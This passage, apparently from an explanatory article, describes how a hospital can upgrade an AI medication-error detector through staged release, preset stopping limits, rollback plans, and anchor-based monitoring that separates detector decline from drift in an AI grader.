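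Even when no regulator is involved, a deployer can decide in advance how much to retest after each kind of change. Xu and colleagues propose repeating only the affected stages of the evaluation after a limited change, and repeating all of it if the change alters the risks or the logic behind clinical decisions.

### Releasing in stages

After the silent run, the hospital can let pharmacists rely on the new version for a small share of letters, such as those from one ward. The old version keeps running in the background. If only the old version flags a letter, a pharmacist checks it the same day.

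The hospital should write down its stopping limits before this stage begins, because people who want the upgrade to succeed can explain away almost any single failure. Suppose the earlier test found seven errors per 1,000 letters that only the old version caught. The hospital could stop the release if the live count reaches a set limit within the first 1,000 letters:

| Limit | Chance of stopping if the true rate is 7 | Chance of stopping if the true rate is 14 |
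| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 errors | 17% | 89% |
| 14 errors | 1% | 54% |

The lower limit is probably better, since a needless stop causes a few days' delay, while missing a doubling of the losses could harm patients. Staff can check the count every day without raising the risk of a false stop, because the count can only go up. If it is below the limit after 1,000 letters, it was below the limit on every earlier day.

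The hospital also needs limits on refusals, unreadable replies and delays. A failure such as a missed tenfold overdose could be enough by itself to halt the release. If the first stage goes well, the hospital can use the new version for a quarter of its letters and then for all of them, counting again at each stage.

### Keeping a way back

To return to the old version quickly, the hospital has to keep the whole old detector ready, not just access to the old model. Staff should practise switching back before the release. If they ever do switch back, they should use the old version to recheck every letter that the new version cleared, because some may contain errors that nobody has seen.

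A hospital can switch back only while the provider still offers the old model. Microsoft keeps the previous major version until its retirement date so that customers can do this. A hospital that left GPT-5 a week before its shutdown on 11 December 2026 would have only that week to switch back. With 60 days' notice, a hospital has to fit the testing, the repairs and the staged release into that period and still leave time to switch back. Once the old version is gone, the hospital has to fall back on another model it has already tested, or have pharmacists read the letters themselves.

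Monitoring continues after the full release. False alarms are easy to count because pharmacists see them, but missed errors are hidden among the unflagged letters. In the first example, the new version leaves 941 letters unflagged, and ten of them contain an error. A pharmacist who rereads 100 of these letters a week will find about one error on average, so it could take months to notice that the miss rate has doubled. Incident reports help, but they arrive late and cover only the errors that somebody noticed.

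### Telling a worse detector from a changed grader

Some deployers use a second model to grade the detector's written findings and watch for a fall in the average score. A lower score may mean a worse detector or a stricter grader. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell which.

Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of cases, called anchors. The current grader regularly scores an anchor again, and the software compares the score with the human label. Because the anchors and their labels never change, only a change in the grader can affect the gap between score and label, not a decline in the detector.

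The software turns each comparison into a bet that the grader has changed. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it each time by:

1 + bet × (usual gap − current gap)

A second bet covers changes in the opposite direction. If the grader hasn't changed, neither stake tends to grow, and each has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often someone checks. With five scoring criteria and two directions, there are ten such bets, so the overall risk of a false alarm is at most 10%.

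A separate alarm monitors the system's own scores. If it goes off alone, the software waits for a set number of further cases, called the guard window, before attributing the problem to the system. If the anchor alarm has already gone off or does so within the window, the software attributes the problem to the grader.

Li tested this on human-rated AI replies and summaries, with 60 simulated runs of 1,200 items for each kind of change. The software rescored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item. This table shows how often it gave the verdict that the method prescribes:

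| What changed | Replies | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| The system got worse | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| The grader got a stricter prompt | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Both | 53 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| The grader moved from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

The rows with the stricter prompt, which used a guard window of 300 items, are the best evidence that the method can separate the two causes. The change to Gemini 3.5 Flash was an easier test, because the newer grader was mostly more lenient and the system alarm reacts only to falling scores. It does show that the anchors can reveal a subtle version change, although the typical delay was about 500 items, or about two weeks for a hospital that grades 250 letters a week.

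When both the system and the grader changed, the prescribed verdict was "grader", even though the system had also got worse. A hospital that gets this verdict must therefore fix the grader and then check the system again. The number of anchors also matters. When the only change was an artificially harsher grader, the software wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on the replies with only 50 anchors, rescored after every twentieth item.

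The method did much better than a common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test on recent scores after every new observation. When nothing had changed, the alternative raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs on replies and 67% of the runs on summaries. A hospital that checks a dashboard every day and reacts to each p value below 0.05 would have the same problem.

The hospital could also use a similar set of fixed cases to monitor the detector, though Li doesn't test this. Every night it could run the same 200 labelled letters through the live detector. A new letter template or a different mix of patients can't affect those results, so a change larger than the usual variation between runs would mean the model, prompt, settings or parser had changed. If the provider had rerouted the hospital's requests to a newer model, staff could find out the next morning.
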